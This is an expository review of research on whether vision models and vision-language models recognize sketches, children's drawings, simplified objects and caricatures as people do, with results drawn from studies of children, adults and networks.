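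The wording of the question also matters. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM where parts were in sketches, including some parts that belonged to entirely different objects. The model never identified a part as missing. One answer was "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing." Asking where the bell was implied that the airplane had one, which may have encouraged the error, but the model evidently didn't check the sketch for a bell.

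VLMs do take some information about parts from the picture. Utintu and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5-13B's attention, which shows which areas of the image the model draws on when it answers. They selected the attention components that concentrated most on small areas. When they asked about a part, the peak of this attention fell on that part 46% of the time. They then switched off the three components they had selected most often and asked whether parts were on the left or right of the sketch. This weakened the model's preference for the correct side much more than switching off three other components in the same layers did. The model still chose the correct side about as often, so these components contributed to the answer but did not determine it.

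### The order in which people draw

People tend to draw the parts of an object in a conventional order, such as the body of a cup before its handle. Utintu and colleagues tested whether VLMs have learned these conventions, using a collection of sketches that records when people drew each part. They gave nine VLMs a finished sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked for the order the person had drawn them in.

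Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, putting 88% of pairs of parts in the same order as people, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 83%, the smallest version of GPT-5 81% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 80%. Eight of the nine VLMs tended to agree more with people on objects that people draw in a consistent order. More than 90% of people's drawings of airplanes and suitcases followed the most common order, compared with fewer than 40% for angels and pigs.

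These results don't by themselves show that the VLMs understood how the sketches were built. The question already named the object and its parts, so a language model might produce the usual order without the image. Utintu and colleagues tested this by replacing the sketch with a blank canvas, leaving out the image, or showing a sketch of something else.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
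| Real sketch | 79% | 46% |
| Blank canvas | 79% | 50% |
| No image | 83% | 51% |

The table shows the share of pairs in the right order. Neither model did significantly better with the real sketch than with any of the three substitutes, on this measure or two others. The only significant difference was that Qwen did better without an image. Its knowledge of drawing order therefore seems to come from the language model, which could have learned it from text.

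LLaVA adds little to this evidence, because it was guessing even when it could see the sketch. The main test also included only sketches drawn in the most common order, so a model could get every answer right just by knowing the convention. The researchers therefore tried sketches drawn in an unusual order, and Qwen's answers did not reliably match the order in which each sketch was drawn. When Qwen had to choose which of two orders belonged to a sketch, it performed at chance with or without the picture.

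Utintu and colleagues didn't run these controls on the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it's uncertain why they scored higher. Those models were the smallest in their families, and the strongest models of late 2026 may use the picture more. But a finished sketch often contains few clues about which line came first, and the researchers didn't test whether people could work out an unusual order from the sketch alone.

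## What do children's drawings, and children as viewers, show?

A six-year-old may draw a rabbit with ears no longer than a dog's and legs that join the body in odd places, because the child is still learning both to control a pen and to pick out what makes a rabbit look like a rabbit. Psychologists have studied such drawings for more than a century, and some now use vision models to score them and learn about the children who drew them. To find out whether a model shares people's concepts, researchers would have to show the same drawings to the model and to people and compare their answers.

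A model can be useful for scoring children's drawings without judging them as people do. For example, a network might score drawings by how steady the lines are, and its scores would still rise with the child's age. Studies that use models to score drawings therefore give only indirect evidence about shared concepts. Experiments that show pictures to both children and models give more direct evidence, though children didn't draw most of those pictures.

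### Scoring drawings with a network

Long, Fan and colleagues set up a touchscreen kiosk in a children's museum to collect drawings for *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* (2024). Each child first traced a square and an irregular shape with a finger, then had 30 seconds to draw each thing named in a video prompt, such as a couch. The collection has 37,770 drawings of 48 categories by 8,084 children aged 2 to 10, with an average age of just over 5. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the drawings, including blank screens and pure scribbles, but kept unrecognizable ones if the child seemed to have tried.

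The researchers scored the drawings with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16 also trained on ImageNet photographs. They took a late layer's representation of each drawing and trained a linear readout to identify which of 48 categories the child was trying to draw. They used 464 drawings per category and tested the readout by cross-validation, so each drawing was labelled by a readout trained on other drawings. The predicted label was right for 38.6% of the drawings, compared with about 2% for guessing.

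A right-or-wrong score treats a barely recognizable clock and an excellent one alike, so Long and colleagues also computed what they call classifier evidence. If $p$ is the probability that the readout gives to the correct category, the evidence is

$$E=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The evidence is 0 when the correct category gets half of the probability, 2.2 when it gets 90%, and −3.9 when it gets 2%.

Drawings by older children were more recognizable. To test whether this only reflected better finger control, more effort or more practice, Long and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used several factors to predict whether the readout would recognize a drawing. An increase of one standard deviation in tracing skill multiplied the odds of recognition by about 1.31. The same increase in age, with tracing skill and effort held constant, multiplied them by about 1.29. The time, ink and number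 of strokes that went into a drawing made no clear difference.

Practice didn't explain how well the readout recognized the drawings either. Fifty parents reported how often their children drew each category. Children seldom drew ice cream, but the readout recognized it well. They often drew dogs, which the readout tended to confuse with similar animals.

The control for motor skill is imperfect. A child's two tracing scores correlated at only 0.60, so they measure skill noisily, and some of the estimated age effect may still come from better motor control. Tracing a visible shape also doesn't require a child to plan a drawing from memory. But even among drawings that the readout recognized, older children's drawings contained more evidence for the right category, so the age effect wasn't just a result of younger children losing interest and producing more failures.

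Human annotators labeled the parts in about 2,000 of the drawings. Older children drew more parts, such as handles on cups and wheels on cars. Most of the younger children drew ears on their rabbits, but many of these rabbits were unrecognizable. Long and colleagues suggest that children also have to learn how to arrange the parts, and that a rabbit's ears may need to be long relative to its head.

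The effect of age is unlikely to be a quirk of VGG-19, because Long and colleagues found it again when they repeated their main analyses with CLIP, which needed no training on children's drawings. But this doesn't establish that either model fails on the same drawings as people do. Baker and colleagues had found that VGG-19 made little use of an object's overall shape, so it might fail to recognize a drawing of a rabbit that people would recognize from the position of its ears.

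### What the misclassified drawings contain

When the readout misclassified a drawing, it tended to label an animal as another animal and an object as another object, more often than the mix of categories would produce by chance. For example, it often gave misclassified drawings of an octopus a high probability of being a spider. It also tended to confuse large objects with other large objects and small objects with other small ones. Both tendencies appeared at every age.

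Long and colleagues take this as evidence of a stage between scribbles and recognizable drawings, in which a child can convey that something is an animal but not which one. That is plausible for the children, but it doesn't show that the network represents what an animal is. Earlier experiments found that adults can judge whether an unrecognizable image comes from an animal because animals tend to have more curves, while large objects tend to be boxier. A readout could separate the drawings in the same way, relying on curvature as a surface statistic.

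### Children guess what other children drew

The researchers later turned the kiosk into a guessing game, which allows some comparison between the network and human viewers. Children saw a drawing by another child and tapped one of four photographs, or a question mark if they didn't know. The photographs showed similar things, such as a dog, a fish, a rabbit and a bird. The analysis covers 1,789 children aged 3 to 10 and 36,615 trials.

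Three-year-olds did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy rose steadily with age. Every age group matched photographs to photographs with 90% to 93% accuracy, so the youngest children understood the game, although the researchers had excluded children who scored below 75% on those trials. The boy Hochberg and Brooks tested could name line drawings at 19 months, but those drawings followed the objects' contours. The difference fits Hertzmann's suspicion that people may have to learn to read children's drawings.

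Long and colleagues then trained a readout to choose between the same four options and tested whether its evidence predicted the children's success. It did at all ages, and somewhat better for older children. These percentages follow from their fitted model, for a typical drawing and child:

| Age of the child guessing | Average evidence | Evidence one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 43% | 54% |
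| Average | 51% | 63% |
| One standard deviation above average | 59% | 71% |

The features that VGG-19 learned from photographs therefore contain information related to what makes a child's drawing recognizable to other children. As with any readout, this doesn't show that the network could have named the drawings by itself. Some agreement between the network and children is also unavoidable, because a drawing that lacks a head and legs is hard for any viewer to recognize. Comparing their wrong answers would be a better test, but Long and colleagues analyzed only whether the children were right.

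Long and colleagues believe the relation is stronger at older ages because older children are better at using the visual details that distinguish the categories. Another possibility is that younger children guess more often, which would weaken the relation between their answers and any property of the drawing. The result held among children who made no mistakes on the photographs, which is evidence against inattention, but an attentive child may still have to guess what a drawing shows. Under either explanation, the network predicts what an eight-year-old will recognize better than what a three-year-old will.

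Children recognized drawings with a moderate number of parts better than those with very few or very many. They also tended to be good at recognizing the categories that other children of the same age drew well, with a correlation of 0.53 across 16 categories. Long and colleagues suggest that drawing and recognition may use the same representation, but they couldn't compare the two abilities within individual children.

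### Drawings of people

In *Human perception and machine vision reveal rich latent structure*, Jensen, Sumanthiran and colleagues (2023) studied how a network and people judge the similarity of children's drawings, which is closer to treating the network as an experimental subject. All 305 drawings showed a human figure. Children made 255 of them, and 25 young adults made the other 50.

The researchers showed 218 online workers one drawing above two others and asked which of the two was more like the top one. They used the 31,832 answers to make a map that placed similar drawings close together. They made the network's map by comparing VGG-19's representations of every pair of drawings, without training a readout.

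The human map followed the usual course of development, from scribbles to circles to complete figures with separate heads and bodies. The network's map seemed to depend more on how large a drawing was, how dense its strokes were and whether it was mainly vertical or horizontal. In a more detailed version of the maps, over 90% of the drawings had a nearest neighbor on one map that was not among their ten nearest on the other.

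Distances on the human map and the network's map correlated at 0.31, so one set accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other. The drawings were also scored on a standard checklist, which counts features such as eyes, arms and clothes. Their positions on the human map explained 84% of the variation in these scores, compared with 36% for the network's map.

The studies used VGG-19's representations differently, which may explain why this result looks much worse than the one from the guessing game. A readout can learn to weight the features that separate rabbits from dogs and ignore the size of the drawing, whereas a plain comparison of representations includes every feature, so size and stroke density may overwhelm the rest. The drawings also belonged to a single category, so training on categories did little to make the network arrange them by how completely they showed a person.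 People know that arms attach to bodies, and can see that a drawing with arms growing out of the head is an early attempt at a person.

Yet the network's map was more useful than the human map for learning about the children. Adding the network's map to the checklist or a rating of drawing quality improved predictions of a child's grip strength and of parents' reports about communication and social skills, while adding the human map did not. These results come from small samples, and the parents' reports covered only 45 children, many of whom contributed more than one drawing. If the results hold up, the network detects something about the child that doesn't much affect how people perceive the drawing.

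### Toddlers and simplified objects

Children can also take the same kinds of tests as models. *Perception of an object’s global shape is best described by a model* cites experiments in which six-month-old infants grouped objects into categories using only their silhouettes. Children can't be tested on finding a named object until they understand the name.

Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test in which toddlers hear the name of one of eight familiar kinds of object and pick the match from a few pictures. The pictures come in five versions: realistic images, silhouettes, blurred images, small patches showing only some features, and simplified objects built from a few volumes like those in Biederman's theory. The children did about as well with silhouettes as with realistic images, so they evidently didn't need texture or any detail inside the outline. They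 did worse with the other three versions.

*Recognition of common object-based categories found in toddler's everyday object naming contexts* reports a similar order for children aged 24 to 36 months, who did worst with the feature patches. The result also depended on how varied the examples of each category were in toddlers' daily lives, which the researchers had measured previously. Children readily recognized the most varied categories from patches but had difficulty with simplified versions of them. A child who has seen a category mostly as similar-looking toys may find it easier to extract an overall shape than one who has seen it in many forms.

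Children begin to recognize very simplified objects between 18 and 24 months. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, note that this ability is related to how many nouns a child knows. Evidence from models, however, suggests that they don't need language to recognize such objects.

*Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?*, a 2025 comparison, tested a wide range of models on the Indiana group's simplified objects. A model succeeded when its representation of a realistic picture was closer to a simplified object of the same category than to one of another category. Models of several kinds reached the estimated level of two-year-olds, including DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions. The best models also came close to toddlers in how much they relied on shape.

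The toddlers' level is only an estimate from other experiments, in which children responded to spoken names. The set of pictures was also small, with eight simplified objects per category. But the comparison does show a difference in how much experience is needed. The successful models had learned from large and varied image collections, while three models trained on first-person video or images, which are somewhat closer to what a toddler sees, did poorly on every test. All the models were also much worse than adults at noticing when half of an animal's silhouette faced the wrong way. Toddlers haven't taken that test, so we don't know how well they can use the arrangement of parts in such pictures.

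### Preschoolers and broken outlines

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition in young children*, tested 128 children aged 3 to 5 on a task that would be hard even for adults. An outline of an object appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with noise patterns before and after it, and the child chose which of two objects it had been. Some children saw complete outlines, while others saw outlines with distorted contours or missing pieces.

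Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did so at every speed with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with distorted ones and only at 250 with incomplete ones. These gaps probably reflect the small number of three-year-olds in each group more than a real limit, since a child who can recognize a distorted outline in 200 milliseconds should also be able to in 250.

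The models had to generalize from photographs to outlines. For each pair of objects, such as an airplane and a car, the researchers trained a classifier only on a model's representations of photographs and tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and between 5 and 300 training photographs, and kept the best result for each model, which gave the models an advantage.

Even so, the models mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or with pieces of the outline missing. They rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. Models did better with recurrence, which lets a network feed its later responses back and process an image more than once, and with training on repainted photographs. A recurrent network trained on 1.5 million images did as well as or better than ConvNeXt, a much larger network trained on about 14 million.

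Like the adults whom Singer and colleagues compared with VGG-16, the children had probably benefited from picture books. The amount of experience also matters. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025), which describes the full journal article that followed, reports that the children outperformed the leading vision models, except for some that had more visual experience than a person could ever have. The gap between preschoolers and models is therefore mainly in efficiency, since a model can reach the children's level but needs far more images to do so.

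Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, asked whether people can recognise objects in distorted photographs only because they have had years of practice. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and found that even those aged 4 to 6 were remarkably robust to the distortions.

Young children do, however, see some images differently from adults. Once adults have seen a photograph, they can recognize a harsh black-and-white version of it that looked meaningless before. According to *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, children younger than about seven to nine don't get this benefit, even when they see the photograph immediately beforehand. When asked to find a hat in such a picture, many four- and five-year-olds pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place. They relied on local outlines in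 these pictures, much as ordinary CNNs do. A model that makes this kind of error therefore differs from adults but may resemble young children.

### Puzzles that young children can solve

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a much-cited comparison between children and VLMs, is a benchmark of 388 visual puzzles. The puzzles ask the viewer to spot small differences, follow tangled lines, imagine solid shapes from another side or continue a pattern. None of the 22 types tests whether the viewer can recognize drawings, so a low score doesn't mean that a model can't recognize a six-year-old's drawing of a rabbit.

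Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the puzzles. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The scores varied greatly between types of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing logical patterns | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 90% | 13% | 32% |
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 21% | 16% |
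| Finding identical patterns | 80% | 15% | 9% |

The children took only a short version with 20 puzzles. All of them came from one school, with 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12). Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. The abstract also compares Gemini's 49.7% on the full benchmark with the six-year-olds' performance, although the children never took the full benchmark.

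Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn what they see into words. A person can follow a winding line without describing it, but a model that reasons "the line goes left, then down" may switch to another line at a crossing. Some of the models' written reasoning contains this mistake. Image generators answer by drawing on the picture instead, yet the best of three solved only 18% of a related set of puzzles, and none solved a single maze. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the difficulty begins before the model puts anything into words.

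When an ear overlaps a head in a sketch, the viewer has to work out which stroke continues where. A model that loses track of lines where they cross could recognize a familiar rabbit from its general appearance but misread an unusual one.

The VLMs in this comparison are no longer the strongest available. Alibaba (2026), for example, released Qwen3.8-Max in August, long after its Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 19.2% on the benchmark. The scores show what models could do around the end of 2025, so they are weak evidence that current models see less well than a three-year-old.

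### Models and children's brains

The comparisons so far concern what children choose. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) instead compared models with brain activity. They used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalp while 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults viewed the same 48 images of faces, toys, scenes and body parts.

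The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the EEG with each model. The dissimilarities between images in CLIP already matched those in the eight-year-olds' EEG to some degree. Models trained only on images, such as DINO and an ordinary ViT, aligned more strongly with the EEG of older participants.

CLIP and the ViT have much in common, so Bersch and colleagues also tested what CLIP added. For the 1,128 pairs of images, they predicted CLIP's dissimilarities from the ViT's:

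$$d_{\text{CLIP}}=a+b\,d_{\text{ViT}}+e.$$

The remainder $e$ is the part of CLIP's organization that the ViT doesn't share. If that part were unrelated to children's brain responses, its correlation with the EEG would be about zero. In eight-year-olds the correlation was 0.12, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers made this comparison at the layer where CLIP and the ViT differed most, which they chose without looking at the EEG.

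CLIP matched something in eight-year-olds' EEG that the ViT did not. Its training on captions could explain this, since children that age have language too, but so could its far larger set of training images. Bersch and colleagues therefore compared CLIP with SimCLR, a self-supervised model, using versions with the same design and the same training images. Here too, CLIP matched something in the children's EEG that the other model did not. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and point out that the two training methods differ in more than the use of language.

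Much of CLIP's match with the EEG came from two broad groupings: image category, and the difference between living and nonliving things. When the researchers removed both from the comparison, the match fell substantially at every age. Both groupings were already present in the children's EEG, and their influence about doubled by adulthood, though cleaner recordings from adults might account for some of that increase. Because there were only four categories of image, a model can match an eight-year-old's brain activity fairly well by separating faces from toys, even if it wouldn't place a toy rabbit closer to a toy dog than to a toy car.

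## Do models recognize caricatures as people do?

A caricature leaves out most of an object, as a sketch does, but also distorts what it keeps. A caricaturist might draw a rabbit with ears longer than its body. This drawing may be easier to recognize than an accurate one, because long ears distinguish rabbits from most other animals. A viewer that only compares proportions with those in photographs should have much more trouble with caricatures than one that represents how rabbits differ from other animals.

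Most of the experiments use faces, so each category is an individual person, and having a concept of someone means being able to recognize new pictures of that person. This is harder than telling rabbits from dogs, because all faces have the same parts in the same arrangement and may differ by only a few millimeters.

### Face space

The psychologist Tim Valentine (1991), in *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*, proposed treating each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, each of which is a way in which faces differ. If $a$ is the average face and $f$ is someone's face, a caricature lies farther out on the line from $a$ through $f$:

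$$c=a+s\,(f-a),\qquad s>1.$$

With $s=1.5$, every difference from the average grows by half. With $s$ between 0 and 1, the differences shrink and the result is an anticaricature.

In this invented example, the average face has a mouth 52 mm wide and a nose 50 mm long. Anna's mouth is 48 mm wide and her nose is 56 mm long. Beth looks a little like her, with a mouth of 50 mm and a nose of 52 mm. The table gives the straight-line distance from each picture of Anna to Anna's and Beth's real faces.

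| Picture of Anna | Mouth | Nose | Distance from Anna | Distance from Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48 mm | 56 mm | 0 | 4.5 |
| Caricature ($s=1.5$) | 46 mm | 59 mm | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Anticaricature ($s=0.5$) | 50 mm | 53 mm | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The caricature and the anticaricature are equally inaccurate, but a viewer who picks the nearest face will recognize Anna in the caricature and mistake the anticaricature for Beth. The viewer would misidentify the caricature if someone else had a 45 mm mouth and a 60 mm nose, but such extreme faces are rare.

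Valentine described two versions of the theory. In one, people encode each face by how it differs from a stored average. In the other, they store only the individual faces they have seen, and a distinctive face is easy to recognize because few others resemble it. The two make similar predictions, so an advantage for caricatures doesn't show that the viewer has stored an average face.

### When caricatures help people

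Early experiments compared hand-drawn caricatures with photographs and found no advantage for the caricatures. But photographs contain much more information, so *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) compared drawings with other drawings. Susan Brennan had written a program that represents a face by 37 lines through 169 points, traced from a photograph. The program lines up the pupils with those of an average face of the same sex, then increases or reduces the distance between each pair of corresponding points.

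Twenty graduate students at Stanford tried to name people from their own department. They saw each person in only one version.

| Drawing | Correctly named | Typical time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Anticaricature (differences reduced by 50%) | 27% | 12.3 seconds |
| Accurate | 38% | 6.4 seconds |
| Caricature (differences increased by 50%) | 33% | 3.2 seconds |

The students named caricatures about twice as fast as accurate drawings, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The times are rough because each student saw six faces in each version and named about a third of them, so a student's typical time is based on about two faces.

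When the graduate students saw all the versions side by side and knew who each person was, they rated the accurate drawing and a 25% caricature as about equally good likenesses. Twenty undergraduates who didn't know the people then rated three of the versions against photographs. They rated the accurate drawings highest and the 25% caricatures no higher than the anticaricatures. The exaggerated versions apparently looked right to the graduate students because they knew the faces, not just because they liked exaggerated pictures.

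Later studies broadly agree that moderate exaggeration does little harm, but disagree on when it helps. *WebCaricature* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1992 study by Robert Mauro and Michael Kubovy as evidence that people sometimes recognize caricatures more easily than photographs. In *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures*, people named caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted pictures in three experiments, two with line drawings and one with photographs. The benefit varied from face to face but was no larger for faces that were already distinctive.

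Studies disagree about whether caricatures help people recognize familiar faces or unfamiliar ones. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* reports that exaggerating a face's shape helped with unfamiliar faces but not with familiar ones, whereas *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* cites work in which the advantage disappeared when the faces were relatively unfamiliar. The first result may arise because a familiar face is already easy to recognize in a good photograph, leaving little room for improvement. The psychologists Lee and Perrett argued that caricatures help with familiar faces when "processing is compromised in some way", for example when the picture appears very briefly. The sparse drawings that the Stanford students saw would also meet this condition, as would the composite faces that police make from eyewitness descriptions.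 *Understanding the multi frame caricature advantage for recognising facial composites*, by Frowd, Young and colleagues, reports that people name these composites more often with the help of a caricature technique.

Researchers also haven't settled whether people remember faces as more distinctive than they are. Bülthoff and Zhao (2019) review studies in which people chose a caricature as the best likeness of someone they knew, and others in which they preferred an anticaricature. To resemble people, a model therefore only has to recognize caricatures about as well as accurate pictures, and better than anticaricatures.

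### Computer-made caricatures

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a face-recognition network meets that standard. The researchers started with laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads. A computer model described each head by how every point on its surface differed from the average head in position and color. The researchers scaled all these differences to 125% to make a caricature, and to 75%, 50% and 25% to make anticaricatures. They rendered every version from five angles under two kinds of lighting, which gave 7,000 images.

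The main network was a 101-layer CNN that had learned to identify 58,020 people from 5.7 million ordinary photographs. It encodes a face as 512 numbers. To decide whether two images show the same person, one computes the cosine similarity of their representations $u$ and $v$,

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional. The network separates people well if pairs of images of the same person score higher than pairs of different people.

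As the faces became more exaggerated, the similarity scores for different people fell. The scores for the same person hardly changed on average but varied less, so angle and lighting mattered less. At 25%, faces of different people grouped together by sex, angle and lighting.

Hill and colleagues measured the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random pair of images of the same person scores higher than a random pair of images of two different people of the same sex. Guessing would give 0.5.

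| Strength of the differences | Main network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 100% (accurate) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 125% (caricature) | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Hill and colleagues also compared each accurate face with the other versions of the same face. The caricature and the 75% anticaricature were both nearly equivalent to the accurate face, while the weaker anticaricatures were less similar.

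They consider this human-like because the network treats a distorted face as the same person, and because exaggeration makes people easier to tell apart. The network had no built-in average face and wasn't trained on caricatures. But nearly all the improvement came from restoring differences that the anticaricatures had removed. The main network already had an AUC of 1.000 on accurate faces, so exaggerating them couldn't raise its score, and the smaller network had very little room to improve.

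Some improvement was also to be expected from how the images were made. If two people's faces are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the difference between their caricatures is

$$c_1-c_2=s\,(f_1-f_2).$$

Exaggerating everyone by 25% therefore makes any two people 25% more different in the 3D model, but adds no difference between two images of the same person. Recognizing a caricature is harder for a person, because the faces they remember are not exaggerated. Comparing caricatures with accurate faces is closer to that task, and in that comparison, exaggerating or reducing a face's differences by 25% had about the same small effect.

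Hill and colleagues didn't test people on these faces, so they couldn't say whether people and the network would confuse the same ones. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, did compare people with networks, though not on caricatures. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked, and compared the results with six networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks. With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted people's judgments about equally well, including one that had learned to name objects instead of faces. The researchers then created pairs on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, some networks predicted people's judgments clearly better than others, but all fell short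 of the noise ceiling. A network can therefore have a roughly human-like face space and still differ from people on faces chosen to expose the differences.

The caricatures were also mild. They looked like photographs of slightly unusual people, with realistic skin and lighting. Artists exaggerate some features more than others, rather than multiplying every difference by 1.25. One caricaturist may triple the size of the chin and ignore the nose, while another does the opposite. Either may also change the person's expression and reduce the hair to three lines. In face space, such a drawing may lie far from the line that runs from the average face through the real one.

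### Artists' caricatures

Computer scientists were slow to study artists' caricatures. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues, 2014) lists many studies on matching photographs to sketches of faces, but only one on caricatures. That study, by Brendan Klare and colleagues, relied on online workers to describe the features of each face for the computer.

Huo and colleagues' benchmark, WebCaricature, made larger tests possible. It has 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 celebrities, collected from the web. In the main identification test, a system must match a caricature to the right person among 126 photographs, each of a different person. Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

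Huo and colleagues tested VGG-Face, a CNN trained only on photographs of faces. Their results depended heavily on how they cropped the pictures. Face-recognition systems often line up faces by the eyes, but in a caricature this can leave the nose and mouth in the wrong place or cut off an enlarged chin. Cropping around the whole face worked much better. The best result, 55%, also required an extra step, trained on the benchmark's own pictures, to make photographs and caricatures comparable.

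Three years later, Ming, Burie and Luqman raised this to 87% in *Cross-modal Multi-task Learning for Graphic Recognition of Caricature Face* (2020). They started with a newer network that had learned from photographs of celebrities, then trained it to name people in caricatures and in photographs, and to decide whether a caricature and a photograph matched.

| System | Right person ranked first | Right person in top ten |
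|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 25% | 62% |
| VGG-Face, lined up by the eyes | 35% | 72% |
| VGG-Face, whole face | 50% | 84% |
| VGG-Face, whole face, with the further step | 55% | 87% |
| Ming and colleagues | 87% | 99% |

The network and the training on caricatures both changed between the last two rows, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Ming and colleagues separated the two effects on another collection, CaVI, by using networks of the same design. One trained on photographs named 98% of photographs but only 54% of caricatures. Another trained on caricatures named 78% of caricatures but only 42% of photographs. As with other drawings, training on the kind of picture being tested helps a great deal. The second network's poor result on photographs suggests that it had learned to recognize caricatures of particular people without learning much about their faces,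 although it had also seen far fewer pictures.

The system matched caricatures to photographs less reliably than even the 87% figure suggests. When Ming and colleagues set it to accept at most one in a thousand wrong matches, it accepted only 46% of the correct ones.

Exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain the difficulty. *WarpGAN* (2018) presents a program that turns photographs into caricatures by changing their shape and style. Two face-recognition systems matched its caricatures to photographs more accurately than they matched hand-drawn ones. Hand-drawn caricatures may be harder to match because artists exaggerate more and can also change the pose, expression and hair.

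People would not necessarily beat these systems. Huo and colleagues write that humans recognize caricatures effortlessly, but neither they nor Ming and colleagues tested people on the benchmark. Someone who follows American politics may instantly recognize a caricature of Barack Obama but not one of a Chinese film star they have never seen. A fair comparison would use celebrities the viewers know well and keep caricatures of those celebrities out of the model's training data.

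### CLIP's multimodal neurons

Matching a caricature to a photograph tests whether a model gives the same answer for both pictures. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI instead looked inside CLIP for units that respond to the same person or subject in very different forms. They called these units multimodal neurons, after a 2005 finding about the human brain. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had recorded from single brain cells in epilepsy patients and found one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

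Goh and colleagues studied versions of CLIP that use a CNN to encode images. They looked for the pictures that made each unit respond most strongly, and generated artificial images designed to have the same effect. One unit responded to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to the word "spider" in an image. Others responded to particular public figures, such as Donald Trump.

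These units group pictures that share almost no pixels, as a concept should. But CLIP's training rewards anything that helps match an image to its caption. A photograph, a cartoon and a poster of the same celebrity are all likely to have the celebrity's name in their captions, so CLIP could learn three separate ways to activate the same unit without using the cartoon's resemblance to the photograph.

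A written word is the clearest case of an association, since the letters in "spider" don't look like a spider. Such associations can cause CLIP to misclassify images. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person would also read the label but would still see an apple.

However, a unit's association with a name doesn't rule out a concept. The brain cell also responded to Halle Berry's name, and nobody concludes that the patient had no concept of her. The test, by the definition used here, is whether the unit also responds to pictures unlike those in training, such as the first caricature ever drawn of a person who appears in CLIP's training data only in photographs. The 2021 study couldn't test this because it didn't control the training data. The experiments that removed drawings from that data give reason to doubt that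 the unit would respond, but they tested kinds of object and didn't examine individual units.

### Vision-language models and strangers' faces

If a VLM connects pictures of a person mainly through the person's name, it should have more trouble connecting pictures of people it can't name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) examines this by comparing AI-generated pictures of celebrities with AI-generated faces of people who don't exist. Each celebrity had four pictures and counted as known to a VLM if the VLM named at least one of them correctly. The paper also makes similar comparisons between familiar shapes and random squiggles. It concludes that VLMs neglect visual detail in favor of "semantic anchors", the things they can name. This fits the association account, although the pictures of celebrities were not caricatures.

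Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, tested VLMs on the faces of strangers. The VLMs rated from 0 to 100 how likely an ordinary photograph and an infrared or thermal image were to show the same person. A small network trained for such comparisons beat all of them, and in most of the tests so did a similar network trained only on ordinary photographs. The VLMs did best with near-infrared images, which resemble gray photographs, and worst with thermal images, which look quite different.

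These models were open, had at most 32 billion parameters, and were much weaker than the leading VLMs of late 2026. A thermal image also lacks the exaggeration that can make a caricature easy to recognize. The results therefore show only that these VLMs were poor at matching unfamiliar faces when the type of image changed.

Unlike caricatures, cartoon characters have no real face to compare with the drawing, so recognizing Mickey Mouse means matching a new drawing to earlier ones. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) describes iCartoonFace, a collection of nearly 400,000 images of 5,013 characters, and a test that matches faces in 100 animated films to each film's cast. The paper uses a face-recognition CNN and DINOv2 instead of VLMs. A VLM that names Mickey Mouse may have been trained on thousands of captioned drawings of him, so a stricter test would show the model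 one drawing of a new character and check whether it recognizes that character in another artist's style.

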